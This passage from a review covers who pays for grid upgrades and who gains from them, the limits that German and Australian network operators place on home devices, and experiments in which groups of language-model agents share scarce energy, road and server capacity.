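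This result covers roughly the first three years after demand rises, and the price reduction shrinks over time. It also comes from decades in which hardly any home had a scheduling agent. An agent changes when a car charges, not how much energy it needs, so it adds almost nothing to the sales that pay for the network. But it can determine whether the network needs an upgrade. If agents create a rebound peak on a transformer already at capacity, the cost of upgrading it can cancel the saving that the cars would otherwise have brought to their neighbours.

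Good coordination can reduce the need for grid upgrades. *Quantifying the power grid hosting capacity gained by coordinating distributed solar* (2026) studied a feeder with about 840 homes. The feeder could supply heat pumps in 9% of the homes without coordination and in 55% with it. The additional heat pumps draw about 1.2 MW, and strengthening the grid to supply them would cost $0.7 million to $1.5 million, or about $830 to $1,800 for every home on the feeder. These cost figures rest on a national estimate of upgrade costs and do not subtract the cost of coordination. Still, they show that households without a heat pump can benefit from flexibility that other people provide, perhaps by putting up with colder rooms.

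### Rich and poor neighbourhoods

How upgrade costs are divided between income groups depends on where the upgrades are. Li and Jenn (2025), in *Evaluating Equity in Distribution Grid Access with California's Electric Vehicle Expansion*, combined data on more than 5,000 Californian feeders with simulated electric vehicle charging for 2035. Communities with more pollution and poverty had fewer electric cars per person but a larger share of feeders that needed an upgrade. One reason is that these areas have more industry, commerce and farming, and so more charging at workplaces and truck depots. Some upgrades in poor neighbourhoods will therefore serve vehicles that residents do not own.

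The upgrades there were smaller on average, and Li and Jenn conclude that costs and benefits are roughly proportional across communities. Areas with high consumption subsidize upgrades elsewhere through their bills. This is reassuring about neighbourhoods, but an average over all the customers on a feeder cannot show whether households without a car pay for those with one.

In Europe, the concern is that richer households will electrify first while everyone pays for the network upgrades. *Who pays for and who benefits from energy network transformation* (2026) warns that people in energy poverty, more than 46 million in Europe, could contribute too much to upgrades that mainly benefit the affluent. Charging every household the same amount, like cutting everyone's heating equally, would burden some households more than others. Similarly, Flinner et al. (2026) found that in Germany the extra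 cost of a heat pump over a fossil-fuel boiler is about the same in euros for all income groups, so it takes a larger share of a low income.

Where a household connects to the grid can matter as much as its income. De Carvalho and colleagues explain that homes far from the substation are more likely to have their solar output cut because voltage problems appear there first. They add that a network operator who divides capacity purely for efficiency makes this disadvantage permanent.

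### Who loses the cheap hours

Some households already do their washing or heat their water at night because power is cheap then. When many agents move charging into those hours, the price rises. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* describes this feedback. In the earlier example with two million cars, the price between 03:00 and 04:00 rose from €14 to €44 per MWh. A household on a real-time price whose electric heaters use 5 kWh in that hour would pay 15 cents more each night. But if the cars would otherwise have charged in the early evening, the evening price falls, which benefits people who cannot shift their demand. So the households that lose are probably those that had already shifted their use to the night, not necessarily those with the least flexibility.

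Tariff reform could hurt the least flexible households more directly. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Delivering a fair household energy transition* points out that households that can afford a battery, an electric car or a hot-water tank can profit from hours when electricity is cheap, while others cannot do so in the same way. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem is reviewing how customers pay for the energy system. The End Fuel Poverty Coalition, a campaign group, objects to fixed charges that vary with the time of use. It expects them to reward affluent, flexible homes and penalize vulnerable customers who cannot shift demand or cannot have a working smart meter at home.

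The alternatives would also leave some people worse off. Ofgem's *Energy system cost allocation and recovery review* reports that 55% of the household consumers who responded wanted standing charges, the fixed daily part of the bill, to be reduced or abolished. Many of them wanted a higher price per kilowatt-hour instead, so that heavy users pay more. But some poor households are heavy users, for example because of illness or bad insulation. Energy UK, which represents energy companies, cites evidence from Ofgem that simply raising the price per kilowatt-hour could leave 2.3 million low-income households worse off.

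Li and Jenn would base fixed charges on how much customers use the local grid, instead of on income alone. If the charge depended on a household's demand in the transformer's busiest hours, owners whose agents create a rebound peak would pay for more of the damage. But a poorly insulated home with electric heating would also pay more, because it needs the most power on the same cold nights and has no agent that can safely turn the heating down.

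## Language-model agents that share a limited supply

The learning agents in the simulated Vermont homes learned from a numerical reward. A language model can instead be given its goal in writing, such as keeping one household supplied. In tests where several such agents draw on the same supply, they often ask for too much and sometimes leave capacity unused. But the tests are simple games, and their best-known conclusion, that smarter agents do worse when capacity is scarce, rests on an unfair comparison.

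### Four households and one energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models act as four households that share an energy reserve. Each household has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and needs 10 kWh at night, though it can switch off up to 3 kWh of that demand. It can store the surplus in its own battery or give it to the reserve. At night it uses its own battery first and can request the rest, normally 2.75 kWh, from the reserve. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the remainder from the utility at a high price.

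The reserve has a capacity $K$ of 60 kWh and starts half full. When it holds $S$ kWh, it gains

$$r S \left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

each day, where $r$ is the refill rate. Fisheries scientists use the same curve for fish stocks. The daily gain is largest, at $rK/4$, when the reserve is half full, and it is zero when the reserve is empty. Heavy use also reduces the capacity.

Together the households need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The researchers kept this need constant and varied the refill rate to create four levels of scarcity. Each run lasted 24 days and used four copies of one model, with ten runs for each combination. The table shows the reserve gap, which is the average shortfall below half full, divided by the half-full level. The gap is 0 if the reserve is at least half full at the end of every night and 1 if it is always empty.

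| Condition | Largest daily refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refill equals need | 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Scarcity | 10.00 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Greater scarcity | 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Each agent was told to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The agents were also told that heavy use would lower the reserve's capacity for everyone, but they were not asked to cooperate and could not communicate. When supply was scarcer, the households emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, on average between day 14 and day 20.

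Each household needed to use only about half a kilowatt-hour less a night for the reserve to last. Each agent could see the expected refill, 9.17 kWh on the first day, and knew that four households shared it, so it could have calculated its share as 2.3 kWh.

Purchases from the utility account for only part of the loss. Once the reserve was empty, the four households were 11 kWh short every night, or about 110 kWh over the last ten nights of a typical Grok run. They bought only 28 kWh in the whole run, so they must have cut their use by roughly 80 kWh. If they had spared the reserve from the start, they would have had to cut their use by about 48 kWh.

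To check whether the depletion was avoidable, the researchers calculated a social-planner benchmark, in which one planner chose a common rule for all four households to maximize their combined service over time. When each day's service counted for 95% as much as the previous day's, the planner kept the reserve at least half full in every condition. In a second benchmark, each household acted only in its own interest. The households still preserved the reserve at 95%, but they drained it at 90%, with gaps of 0.36 and 0.58 in the two scarce conditions.

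Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the depletion. The language models did about as badly as self-interested households that give little weight to later days. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that a poor understanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern. The agents also received no record of earlier days, which made a steady decline harder to notice. When the researchers had the models reason for longer, Gemini's gap fell from 0.46 to 0.10, but the other two did not improve.

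### When only some households give way

In the reserve experiment, every household used the same model. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) study what happens when only some people delegate their appliance scheduling to a considerate agent. They used mathematical models and reinforcement learning, without language models or human participants.

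In their example, two households each want to run a 5 kW appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. Electricity costs $5 per kWh while total demand is at most 5 kW, and $10 when both appliances run. Each hour of delay costs a household $30 in inconvenience. If both start at once, each pays $500. If one waits ten hours, each pays $250 for electricity, but the one that waits bears another $300 in inconvenience. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $800, yet the household that waits is $50 worse off, so neither volunteers. If they took turns waiting from day to day, each household's average cost would be $400 a day, including inconvenience.

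Whether turn-taking pays depends on how much the households value later days. Set the extra cost of running both appliances at once to 1 and the extra cost of giving way to $1+p$, so that $p$ is 0.2 in the example. Let $\delta$ be the weight of each day relative to the day before. A household that gives way first and then every second day is better off than under permanent congestion if

$$\frac{1+p}{1-\delta^2} < \frac{1}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p < \delta$$

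Agents do not always learn to take turns, even when it would benefit them. In simulations where agents gradually switched to whichever strategy did best, with $p$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at 0.51, most pairs kept running their appliances at the same time. Perera and colleagues therefore added a bonus to the reward that agents learn from. An agent earns the bonus when it gives up its cheapest choice in a way that lowers other people's costs, provided that its own costs are also falling. It can calculate the bonus from total demand and prices, without data on individual neighbours. With the bonus, agents took turns even when $\delta$ was low, and costs fell by about 25%.

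When only one side used the bonus, both sides paid less than when neither did, but the side without it could save more. With $p$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at 0.51, the formula gives a saving of less than 1% for a household that gives way first and 49% for its neighbour. With $\delta$ at 0.95, the savings are 23% and 27%. By the same formula, a household that gives way first loses money whenever $p$ is larger than $\delta$, although Perera and colleagues conclude that adopters face no structural penalty. An agent that mainly benefits the neighbours would be hard to sell, given how few Californian drivers accepted managed charging even when the utility paid them.

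### Do simpler agents do better when capacity is scarce?

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for between one and six slots, as seven cars might compete for a few charging points. The system overloads when more agents request a slot than there are slots. Johnson concludes that sophisticated agents cause more overload than simple ones when there are slots for fewer than about half the agents, and less when there are more slots. A city with seven cars and two charging points should therefore run the same cheap software in every car.

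The sophisticated agents use small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. The model receives the number of agents that requested a slot in each recent round and assigns a probability to each possible number for the next round. Separate code adds up the probabilities of all numbers that fit within the capacity. A setting called the disposition determines how strongly the agent follows or opposes this forecast, and a weighted random draw then decides whether it requests a slot. In the more advanced versions, the dispositions change through trial and error, and in the most advanced one the agents also form groups. The simplest agents make no forecast, and each requests a slot with probability $C/N$, where $C$ is the number of slots and $N$ is the number of agents.

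This rule gives the simple agents the most important information about the problem, because it makes their average demand equal the capacity. The sophisticated agents never learn $C$ or $N$. In the main experiments, their dispositions start evenly spread between always following the forecast and always opposing it. If the forecasts agree, the seven agents request a slot with an average probability of one half, whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that average demand in the most advanced version stays at around three to four agents instead of rising with the number of slots.

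The table shows how much this matters by comparing the chance of an overload when seven agents use a coin weighted to the capacity, as Johnson's simple agents do, with the chance when they use a fair coin.

| Slots | Weighted coin ($C/7$) | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin does worse with up to three slots and better with four or more, so the crossover lies at a ratio of about 0.5, where Johnson also found it. With one slot, the fair coin overloads the system 94% of the time, close to the 91.5% Johnson measured for the most advanced agents. A crossover at this ratio therefore requires no intelligence. The experiment shows the value of knowing the capacity but offers little support for the claim that simpler agents are safer when supply is scarce.

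Johnson's comparison between the two most advanced versions is fairer because neither has information about the capacity. Forming groups lowered the overload rate by about 12 percentage points when there were two slots but generally raised it when slots were plentiful.

In the ten-home example, even the weighted coin would cause an overload 35% of the time.

### Larger models and the scoring rule

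In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models and told them the number of agents and the capacity. With four agents and two slots, groups of large models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents that each decided by flipping a weighted coin would do so in 31%.

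Here the agents had the information, but the scoring rule encouraged them to request slots too often. An agent gained a point if it requested a slot and there was room, or if it held back and the system overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point, so an agent that held back to prevent an overload lost a point whenever it succeeded. If all four agents request a slot with a probability of about 0.65, none can improve its expected score by changing only its own probability, and the system overloads 57% of the time. The smaller models did about as well as agents using that strategy would. The larger models did worse, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities assigned to the agents and in how randomness was added.

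Those personalities had a larger effect than model size. In groups of three large-model agents competing for one slot, the overload rate was 25% when the instructions described every agent as cautious and 89% when they described every agent as optimistic. A scheduling company could therefore change the load on a network by editing one sentence in its agents' instructions.

Mori and Johnson suspect that overload is common because the models reason alike. If each of $N$ agents requests a slot with probability $p$ and any two agents' choices have correlation $\rho$, the variance of total demand $A$ is

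$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = N p (1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For 100 homes, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance almost 11 times as large as it would be if the homes chose independently, and a planner who follows Boiteux and Stasi's rule would need a larger transformer. But correlation does not seem to have caused the overloads in the groups with a single personality. These groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98 on a measure of diversity, where 3 means that three agents' choices are uncorrelated. Most of them overloaded the system because each agent asked too often.

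### Shared errors and shared messages

Agents from different companies may not make independent choices. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, more commonly when the models are accurate. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Two competing schedulers could misread a tariff in the same way.

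A message sent to every agent can also lead them to make the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini choose between two identical roads every day. The trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip to 26 minutes by switching, but few did, even after 100 rounds.

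Claude and Gemini models responded to the warning in the same direction but did not settle on one road. Groups of people stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

Ezaki and colleagues name electricity demand as another area where agents could interpret a message the same way. If a network operator warned every charging agent that 02:00 would be busy, the agents might all avoid 02:00 and crowd into another hour. Warning only some of them could work better. In a travel experiment with 20 agents, the average travel time was 71 minutes when no agent received a warning. It fell to 65 minutes when five agents received one and the others saw only the previous day's travel times.

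How software describes a situation can affect agents' behavior as much as what it reports. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents with no goal on a circle. At each step, an agent read where the others were relative to itself and moved forward, moved back or stayed. When GPT-5.4-mini read the positions as six summary numbers, the agents gathered at one point in all 12 runs in which their moves could bring them together, but they never did when it read a 24-row table. Claude showed the reverse pattern when each move was large.

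Developers therefore cannot rely on one format to keep every model's agents from synchronizing. However, the summary omits detail that the table contains, so this comparison does not show the effect of wording alone. In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT the same summary numbers in a different layout, and its choices changed in some situations. They did not test whether layout alone can make a whole group synchronize.

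### Capacity that nobody uses

Agents that respond alike can also leave added supply unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to complete on one of two servers before a deadline. The smaller server could process two jobs per round throughout. The larger server had failed and then recovered, and could now process six jobs per round, but the status report was two rounds old and still showed it as unavailable.

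In a controlled test, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried the larger server unless the instructions explained that a failed server could recover. In one version of the full game, adding this 69-word explanation reduced Luna's missed deadlines from 61% to 7%.

Even when the agents knew about the recovery, they did not spread out. In the last round of another test, nine jobs remained and the two servers could complete eight. The researchers showed every agent a record of a successful request to the larger server. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 then sent almost every job there, so they completed about six jobs and left the smaller server idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs on average. Agents that independently chose the larger server with a probability of 0.74 would have completed 7.4.

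Giving each agent its own random number, without explaining its purpose, raised the average to about 7.4 completed jobs for both Sol and Gemini. The numbers helped because they differed. When all nine Sol agents received the same number, they averaged only 5.1 jobs. Haiku agents kept choosing the larger server whatever number they received, but they spread out when the instructions assigned a server to each range of numbers. The random delay in British chargers also separates devices that receive the same signal, but ordinary code enforces it, so it works in every charger.

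### How close these games are to a real grid

The groups of four to seven agents are about the right size for a small transformer. Most other features are less realistic. Once the energy reserve is empty, it stops refilling, as a fish stock would, whereas solar panels can recharge an empty battery the next morning. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that this limits how far their results apply to physical storage. In the slot games, an agent gets either a full slot or nothing, but ten car chargers can share a transformer's headroom by each drawing less power.

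Agents in the games also have more reason to hold back than agents that charge cars at home would. Agents that drain the reserve run short themselves, and those that crowd a road lose time, but a household whose car helps to overload a transformer usually still gets its full charge that night.

Whether these results matter yet also depends on whether language models schedule electricity use themselves. According to Jonah and colleagues, in most published systems the language model interprets the user's request and a conventional optimizer or controller makes the final decision. For example, the car-charging agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) turned a written request for seven cars into data for a scheduling tool, and the resulting load peaked at 17.4 kW, under the site's 50 kW limit. *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026) also combines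 a language model with an optimizer, in a home energy system, but includes no measurements from operating equipment.

Jonah and colleagues built an agent that chooses the schedules itself, but they did not test it on real appliances. The closest example to everyday use that they cite is a trial in which language models helped control heating, ventilation and air conditioning in occupied offices. None of these works reports on a group of language-model agents scheduling real devices behind the same transformer, although companies may use such agents without publishing the results.

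When an optimizer makes the final decision, the crowding in these games is less of a concern than the rebound peaks that optimizers already cause. The language model could still worsen those peaks through the deadlines it passes to the optimizer. If one popular model interprets "ready by morning" as 07:00 in every home, it removes some of the differences between households that would otherwise spread the load.

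## Limits set by network operators in Germany and Australia

A network operator can limit the power of each home without knowing whether a timer, an optimizer or a language model schedules the charging there. Operators in Germany and Australia already set such limits. In Germany, an operator facing an overload can reduce the power of large devices to a guaranteed minimum. This rule covers the kind of demand that causes rebound peaks, but few homes have the equipment to receive the operator's signal. Australian operators calculate limits for individual homes throughout the day, so far mainly for the solar power that homes export. Their system already works across a whole state, and the harder problem is how to divide the capacity between homes.

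### Germany's guaranteed 4.2 kilowatts

Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act, together with the energy regulator's rules, lets network operators control certain devices in homes. The current rules, in effect since 1 January 2024, cover newly installed heat pumps, private car chargers, room cooling and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kW. Stadtwerke Bamberg's *Steuerbare Verbrauchseinrichtungen nach §14a EnWG* (2024), a municipal utility's guide, explains that operators have the right and the duty to reduce the power these devices draw, especially when network security is at risk. The list of devices is closed (Stadtwerke Bamberg, 2025), so owners of other devices, such as night storage heaters, cannot volunteer for control in exchange for lower network charges.

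The operator may reduce a device to 4.2 kW for as long as the overload lasts, according to Out-Law News, a legal news service. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had first proposed 3.7 kW. Its June 2023 draft raised this to 4.2 kW so that a heat pump could keep running and most cars could charge enough in two hours to drive 50 kilometres (Bundesnetzagentur, 2023). The limit applies only to power from the grid, so a home can also use its own solar power. A home energy manager can offset devices against each other, for example by turning down the heat pump to let the car charge faster. The owner decides whether the operator controls each device directly or lets the energy manager divide the available power among them.

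An operator may not use this power to save money or to help balance the national grid. VDE's *Zielbild zur Steuerung in der Niederspannung*, a paper by the German electrical engineering association, describes Section 14a as a purely local mechanism that only the responsible network operator may use. The federal government told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that a reduction under the 2022 draft would be a last resort. It would be allowed only if there was a concrete and acute danger to the local network, and the operator would have to prove that danger if the regulator asked.

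In return for accepting these limits, owners get a discount on network charges under the final rules, and operators can no longer refuse to connect their devices (Bundesnetzagentur, 2023).

### How far the minimum protects a transformer

In the ten-home example, ten cars at 4.2 kW draw 42 kW, so the transformer carries 48 kW instead of 76 kW. That is still 18 kW above its rating. The overload also lasts longer, because the cars take three hours and twenty minutes to charge instead of two hours. The 24 kW of headroom is enough for only five cars at the guaranteed minimum, and the operator cannot tell the other five to wait.

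A German transformer usually serves many more homes, but the minimum can be too high there as well. In Hirth's simulated street, 50 of 100 homes have an optimized car with an 11 kW charger. Section 14a would cut the cars' maximum possible demand from 550 kW to 210 kW. Before these cars arrived, the street's load averaged 143 kW in its busiest hours.

The guarantee to drivers therefore prevents the rule from being a hard limit on the transformer's load. The rule makes more sense as a temporary measure, and Stadtwerke Bamberg describes control as a stopgap until the operator has expanded the network.

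### Discounts and a new cheap period

Stromnetz Berlin's *Controllable consumer appliances* describes two discounts that owners can choose between. Module 1 takes a flat amount off the yearly network charge. Module 2 takes a percentage off the charge for each kilowatt-hour the device draws and requires a separate meter. *Paragraph 14a EnWG*, a guide by Eniris, which sells energy-management systems, puts the flat discount at €110 to €190 a year and the percentage at 60%. Household network charges averaged 10.72 cents per kWh in 2025, so a 60% discount saves about 6.4 cents per kWh. At that rate, Module 2 saves more than a flat €160 if the device uses more than roughly 2,500 kWh a year, before the cost of the extra meter.

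Module 3, which owners can combine with Module 1, is a network charge with three rates that depend on the time of day. Operators have had to offer it since 1 April 2025. It is meant to move consumption, especially car charging, to times of low demand. But if an operator sets the same low-rate hours for a whole area, the low rate could cause a rebound peak, as the reward in Alberta did. The operator could then use Section 14a to reduce a peak that its own charges helped create.

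Some operators have been slow to offer the new charge. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Proceedings over failure to implement network tariff reductions for electric vehicles* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the regulator threatened two of them with fines unless they fixed the shortcomings by 30 September, and that it planned action against others.

Other customers probably pay for the discounts through their own network charges. At €160 each, the 239,825 customers on Module 1 at the end of 2024 would receive about €38 million a year. That is small compared with the €110 billion that 82 local network operators expect to need for expansion by 2033, according to *Monitoringbericht 2025* (2025), the annual report by the energy regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) and the competition authority (Bundeskartellamt).

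### Homes that the operator cannot reach

The new rules covered 264,874 metering points at the end of 2024, about 0.5% of the 53 million on Germany's local networks. Owners of another 1.9 million devices had joined the voluntary scheme that applied until 2023. Customers in both groups have accepted control, but an operator also needs a way to send the signal.

Germany's new rules depend on a smart metering system and a control device. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) reports that only 5.5% of all metering points had a smart metering system at the end of 2025. Since the start of 2025, consumers have been entitled to one within four months of ordering it, but some reported long waits before an installed meter sent any data.

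German law required metering companies to equip at least 20% of certain customers with smart meters by the end of 2025. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), this group includes homes that use at least 6,000 kWh a year and homes under Section 14a, which also need a control device. heise online's *Smart meter rollout* reports that 488 of 813 companies missed the target. Westnetz, one of the more successful companies, reached 34.8%. The final target is 90% by the end of 2032.

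If two of the ten homes in the example had a control device, the operator could reduce the load from 76 kW to only 70.4 kW. The rule will do little to reduce the load on most transformers until control devices are common on the streets where the cars are.

### How an Australian operator calculates a limit

In Australia, operators first set limits to manage solar exports from homes. On sunny days, many homes export power at the same time, which raises the voltage on local lines and can overload transformers. Operators used to give each home a fixed export limit, low enough to be safe on the worst day of the year. A dynamic operating envelope replaces the fixed limit with import or export limits that the operator calculates for each connection and updates through the day.

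*Prosumer-Driven Optimisation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes* (Nimalsiri, Mahdavi and Ratnam, 2026), a report for Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes how network operators set these limits. The operator first estimates how much power homes can send back through a transformer before the voltage gets too high or the equipment overheats. Energex, in Queensland, bases this estimate on measurements from network monitors and a model of power flow. SA Power Networks, which runs the local network in South Australia, has fewer measurements and instead sorts its networks by type. For each type, it uses a rule of thumb to convert the voltage limit at customers' homes into a limit on reverse flow at the transformer.

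The operator then forecasts how much of this capacity other homes will use. SA Power Networks uses live weather data to estimate consumption and solar output at every site, then adds up the estimates. The remaining capacity is available to customers with flexible limits.

Suppose a transformer can accept 60 kW of reverse flow. Older solar systems with fixed limits will produce 52 kW in the next quarter-hour, and all the homes together will use 12 kW. The surplus 40 kW flows back through the transformer, which leaves 20 kW for flexible customers. If there are five of them, each gets a limit of 4 kW. When a cloud cuts the older systems' output to 32 kW, the remaining capacity doubles and each limit rises to 8 kW.

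Finally, the operator sends each home its limit and the period it covers. The solar inverter, the device that converts the panels' output for use on the grid, confirms the message, keeps exports within the limit and reports how much it exported. Energex repeats the calculation every five minutes and SA Power Networks every fifteen.

### From 400 homes to a whole state

South Australia tested flexible export limits in more than 400 homes between 2021 and 2023. According to SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for Solar PV Trial Final Report* (2024), the trial was offered to customers who would otherwise have had an export limit of zero or near zero. Since 2023, new solar inverters in the state have had to be able to receive flexible limits.

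New solar customers throughout South Australia can now choose between a flexible export limit of up to 10 kW per phase and a permanent fixed limit. SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports* gives the fixed limit as 0 to 1.5 kW per phase, depending on the area. The company's *Powering ahead* (2025) reports that more than 88% of eligible customers have taken the flexible limit since July 2023. In California, few households accepted managed charging even for a monthly payment. The Australian customers gained by accepting control because the alternative was a much lower limit, whereas the Californian drivers could refuse and keep charging at full power.

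It is less clear how much solar power owners lose to the limits. SA Power Networks' *SAPN response to AER consultation on Flexible Export Limits* reports that the company told trial customers to expect a 10 kW limit 98% of the time. The other 2% is about 175 hours a year. Restrictions are most likely when the sun is strong, so owners could lose more than 2% of their potential exports. The company is now building a way for customers to see the limits it sends them.

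Other operators are also introducing flexible limits. In Victoria, Powercor's *Flexible exports is coming* (2026) announced flexible export limits from 1 July 2026 for customers who would otherwise have an export limit of zero. Import limits, which would be needed to prevent a rebound peak from car charging, are less common. SA Power Networks offers businesses lower charges if they accept varying limits on both imports and exports.

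### Five homes at different distances

Operators have so far mostly divided capacity equally. SA Power Networks uses a "waterline" method, which starts with equal limits and redistributes whatever some homes cannot use. If five homes share 20 kW and one has only 1 kW to export, the other four can export 4.75 kW each.

Equal division is harder to justify when voltage is the constraint, because exports from the far end of a line raise it most. Nimalsiri and her co-authors calculate the voltage at home $i$ as

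$$V_i = V_0 + \sum_k Z_{ik} I_k$$

where $V_0$ is the voltage at the transformer without any load, $I_k$ is the current that home $k$ sends into the line, and $Z_{ik}$ measures how strongly that current affects home $i$. For two homes on the same phase, $Z_{ik}$ depends mainly on how much of the line they share.

Suppose five homes stand at equal distances along one line and each wants to export 5 kW. The voltage at the transformer is 244 volts, and the Australian maximum is 253 volts. Each kilowatt raises the voltage by 0.2 volts in every section of line it passes through. Power from home 1, next to the transformer, passes through one section, and power from home 5 passes through all five. The rise at home 5 is therefore

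$$0.2\,(P_1 + 2P_2 + 3P_3 + 4P_4 + 5P_5)$$

and must not exceed 9 volts. The transformer can accept 20 kW in total.

| Division | Limits for homes 1 to 5 (kW) | Total (kW) | Voltage at home 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, ignoring voltage | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 256 V |
| Equal shares | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 253 V |
| Greatest total export | 5, 5, 5, 3.75, 0 | 18.75 | 253 V |
| Greatest product of limits | 5, 5, 3.3, 2.5, 2 | 17.8 | 253 V |

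Equal shares would use all of the transformer's capacity if not for the voltage limit, which leaves 5 kW unused. Home 5 is at the end of the street, so each kilowatt it exports uses as much of the permitted voltage rise as 5 kW from home 1. Total exports are therefore greatest when home 5 is not allowed to export at all.

The method in the last row sets the five limits so that their product is as large as possible, which means no home can end up with zero. This gives 95% of the greatest total, but Home 5 still gets less than it would with equal shares.

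The benefit of the waterline method also depends on location. If home 5 has only 1 kW to export, the other four homes' limits can rise from 3 to 4 kW. If home 1 has only 1 kW, the others' limits rise by just 0.14 kW each.

Nimalsiri and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated Australian network where 90 homes had solar panels. Equal limits of about 1.07 kW per home allowed 99 kW of exports in total. Maximizing the total raised it to 260 kW, but one home at the end of the line that wanted to export 3.65 kW could not export anything. The method that maximizes the product allowed 248 kW in total and let that home export 0.9 kW.

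Under the proposed method, homes first report how much they intend to export. The operator then keeps each limit as close as possible to the request, giving extra weight to homes that are badly placed or have received less than they asked for in the past. This allowed 272 kW in total and gave the home at the end 1.78 kW. A version without the weights reached 285 kW, more than the method designed to maximize the total. That should be impossible if both methods are subject to the same constraints. The maximizing method probably gave some homes capacity they could not use, such as a limit of 4.9 kW for a home that wanted to export 3.9 kW. Asking homes for their plans may therefore help largely because it avoids this waste, which the waterline method also partly avoids.

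### Objections and replies

Both countries' limits depend on knowing the state of local wires, which operators have traditionally measured very little. In the five-home example, if each section of line raised the voltage by 0.25 volts per kilowatt instead of 0.2, equal limits of 3 kW would push home 5 above 255 volts. Operators usually add a safety margin to allow for poor data. Keeping one volt in reserve would lower each limit from 3 to 2.67 kW, so owners would lose 11% of their exports even when nothing goes wrong. More frequent updates and more smart meters would allow smaller margins. A German operator acts only when there is an actual danger, so it does not need to forecast every home's load, but it must detect the danger in time.

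Another objection is that limits waste flexibility. Members of the Bundestag asked why batteries count as controllable loads when they could help prevent overloads. However, Section 14a restricts only the power a battery draws, so the battery can still discharge and relieve the transformer. The more serious loss occurs when a national surplus of power coincides with a local overload, because the battery then cannot absorb cheap power that the system operator wants used.

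Outside such periods, an agent can respond freely to prices within its limit. SA Power Networks' *MAS Trial Report* (2026) describes a trial in which retailers paid customers for permission to reduce their solar output when wholesale prices were negative. The trial partners developed ways for the retailers' software to work alongside the network's limits.

Privacy matters more if operators base limits on intended exports, because a household's plans for the next few hours can reveal when people are at home. Owners might also overstate their intended exports to get a higher limit. Nimalsiri and colleagues suggest checking requests against the size of the equipment and past meter readings, which would mean collecting still more data. Equal limits require less information about each household, an advantage their simulation does not account for.

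In Germany, critics also object to the loss of choice. Owners of new devices cannot opt out, although they can decide how their home meets the limit. *Die Zukunft von § 14a EnWG* (2025), from the energy research institute Fraunhofer IEE, discusses this objection along with missing meters and the need to expand the grid. Compulsion avoids the low enrolment that weakened the Californian program, and the discount and guaranteed minimum make it easier to defend.

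### When a limit arrives late or not at all

An agent must not treat silence as permission. Under the Australian communication standard, an inverter that cannot get a new limit within a set time has to return to a low fixed one, for example 1.5 kW per phase. The agent's limit at time $t$ is therefore

$$\bar P_t = \begin{cases} \text{the operator's limit} & \text{if } t \text{ is within its period of validity} \\ \text{the fallback limit} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

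The limit for 12:00 to 12:15 might arrive at 12:05. If the previous limit expired at noon and the standard allowed no grace period, the agent would use the fallback limit until 12:05 and the new limit until 12:15. If the message arrived at 12:20, the agent would ignore it. Continuing with the last known limit would be more profitable but unsafe, because the operator may have been trying to lower it.

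The fallback limit is safe only if the operator has reserved enough network capacity for it. In the five-home example, equal limits of 3 kW are safe because a home that loses its connection has its limit cut to 1.5 kW. But when the operator maximizes total exports, home 5 has a limit of zero. If home 5 loses its connection, its limit rises to 1.5 kW, and if it exports that much while the others use their full limits, the voltage rises to 254.5 volts. An operator that gives some homes a limit below the fallback must reserve capacity for them or set a lower fallback.

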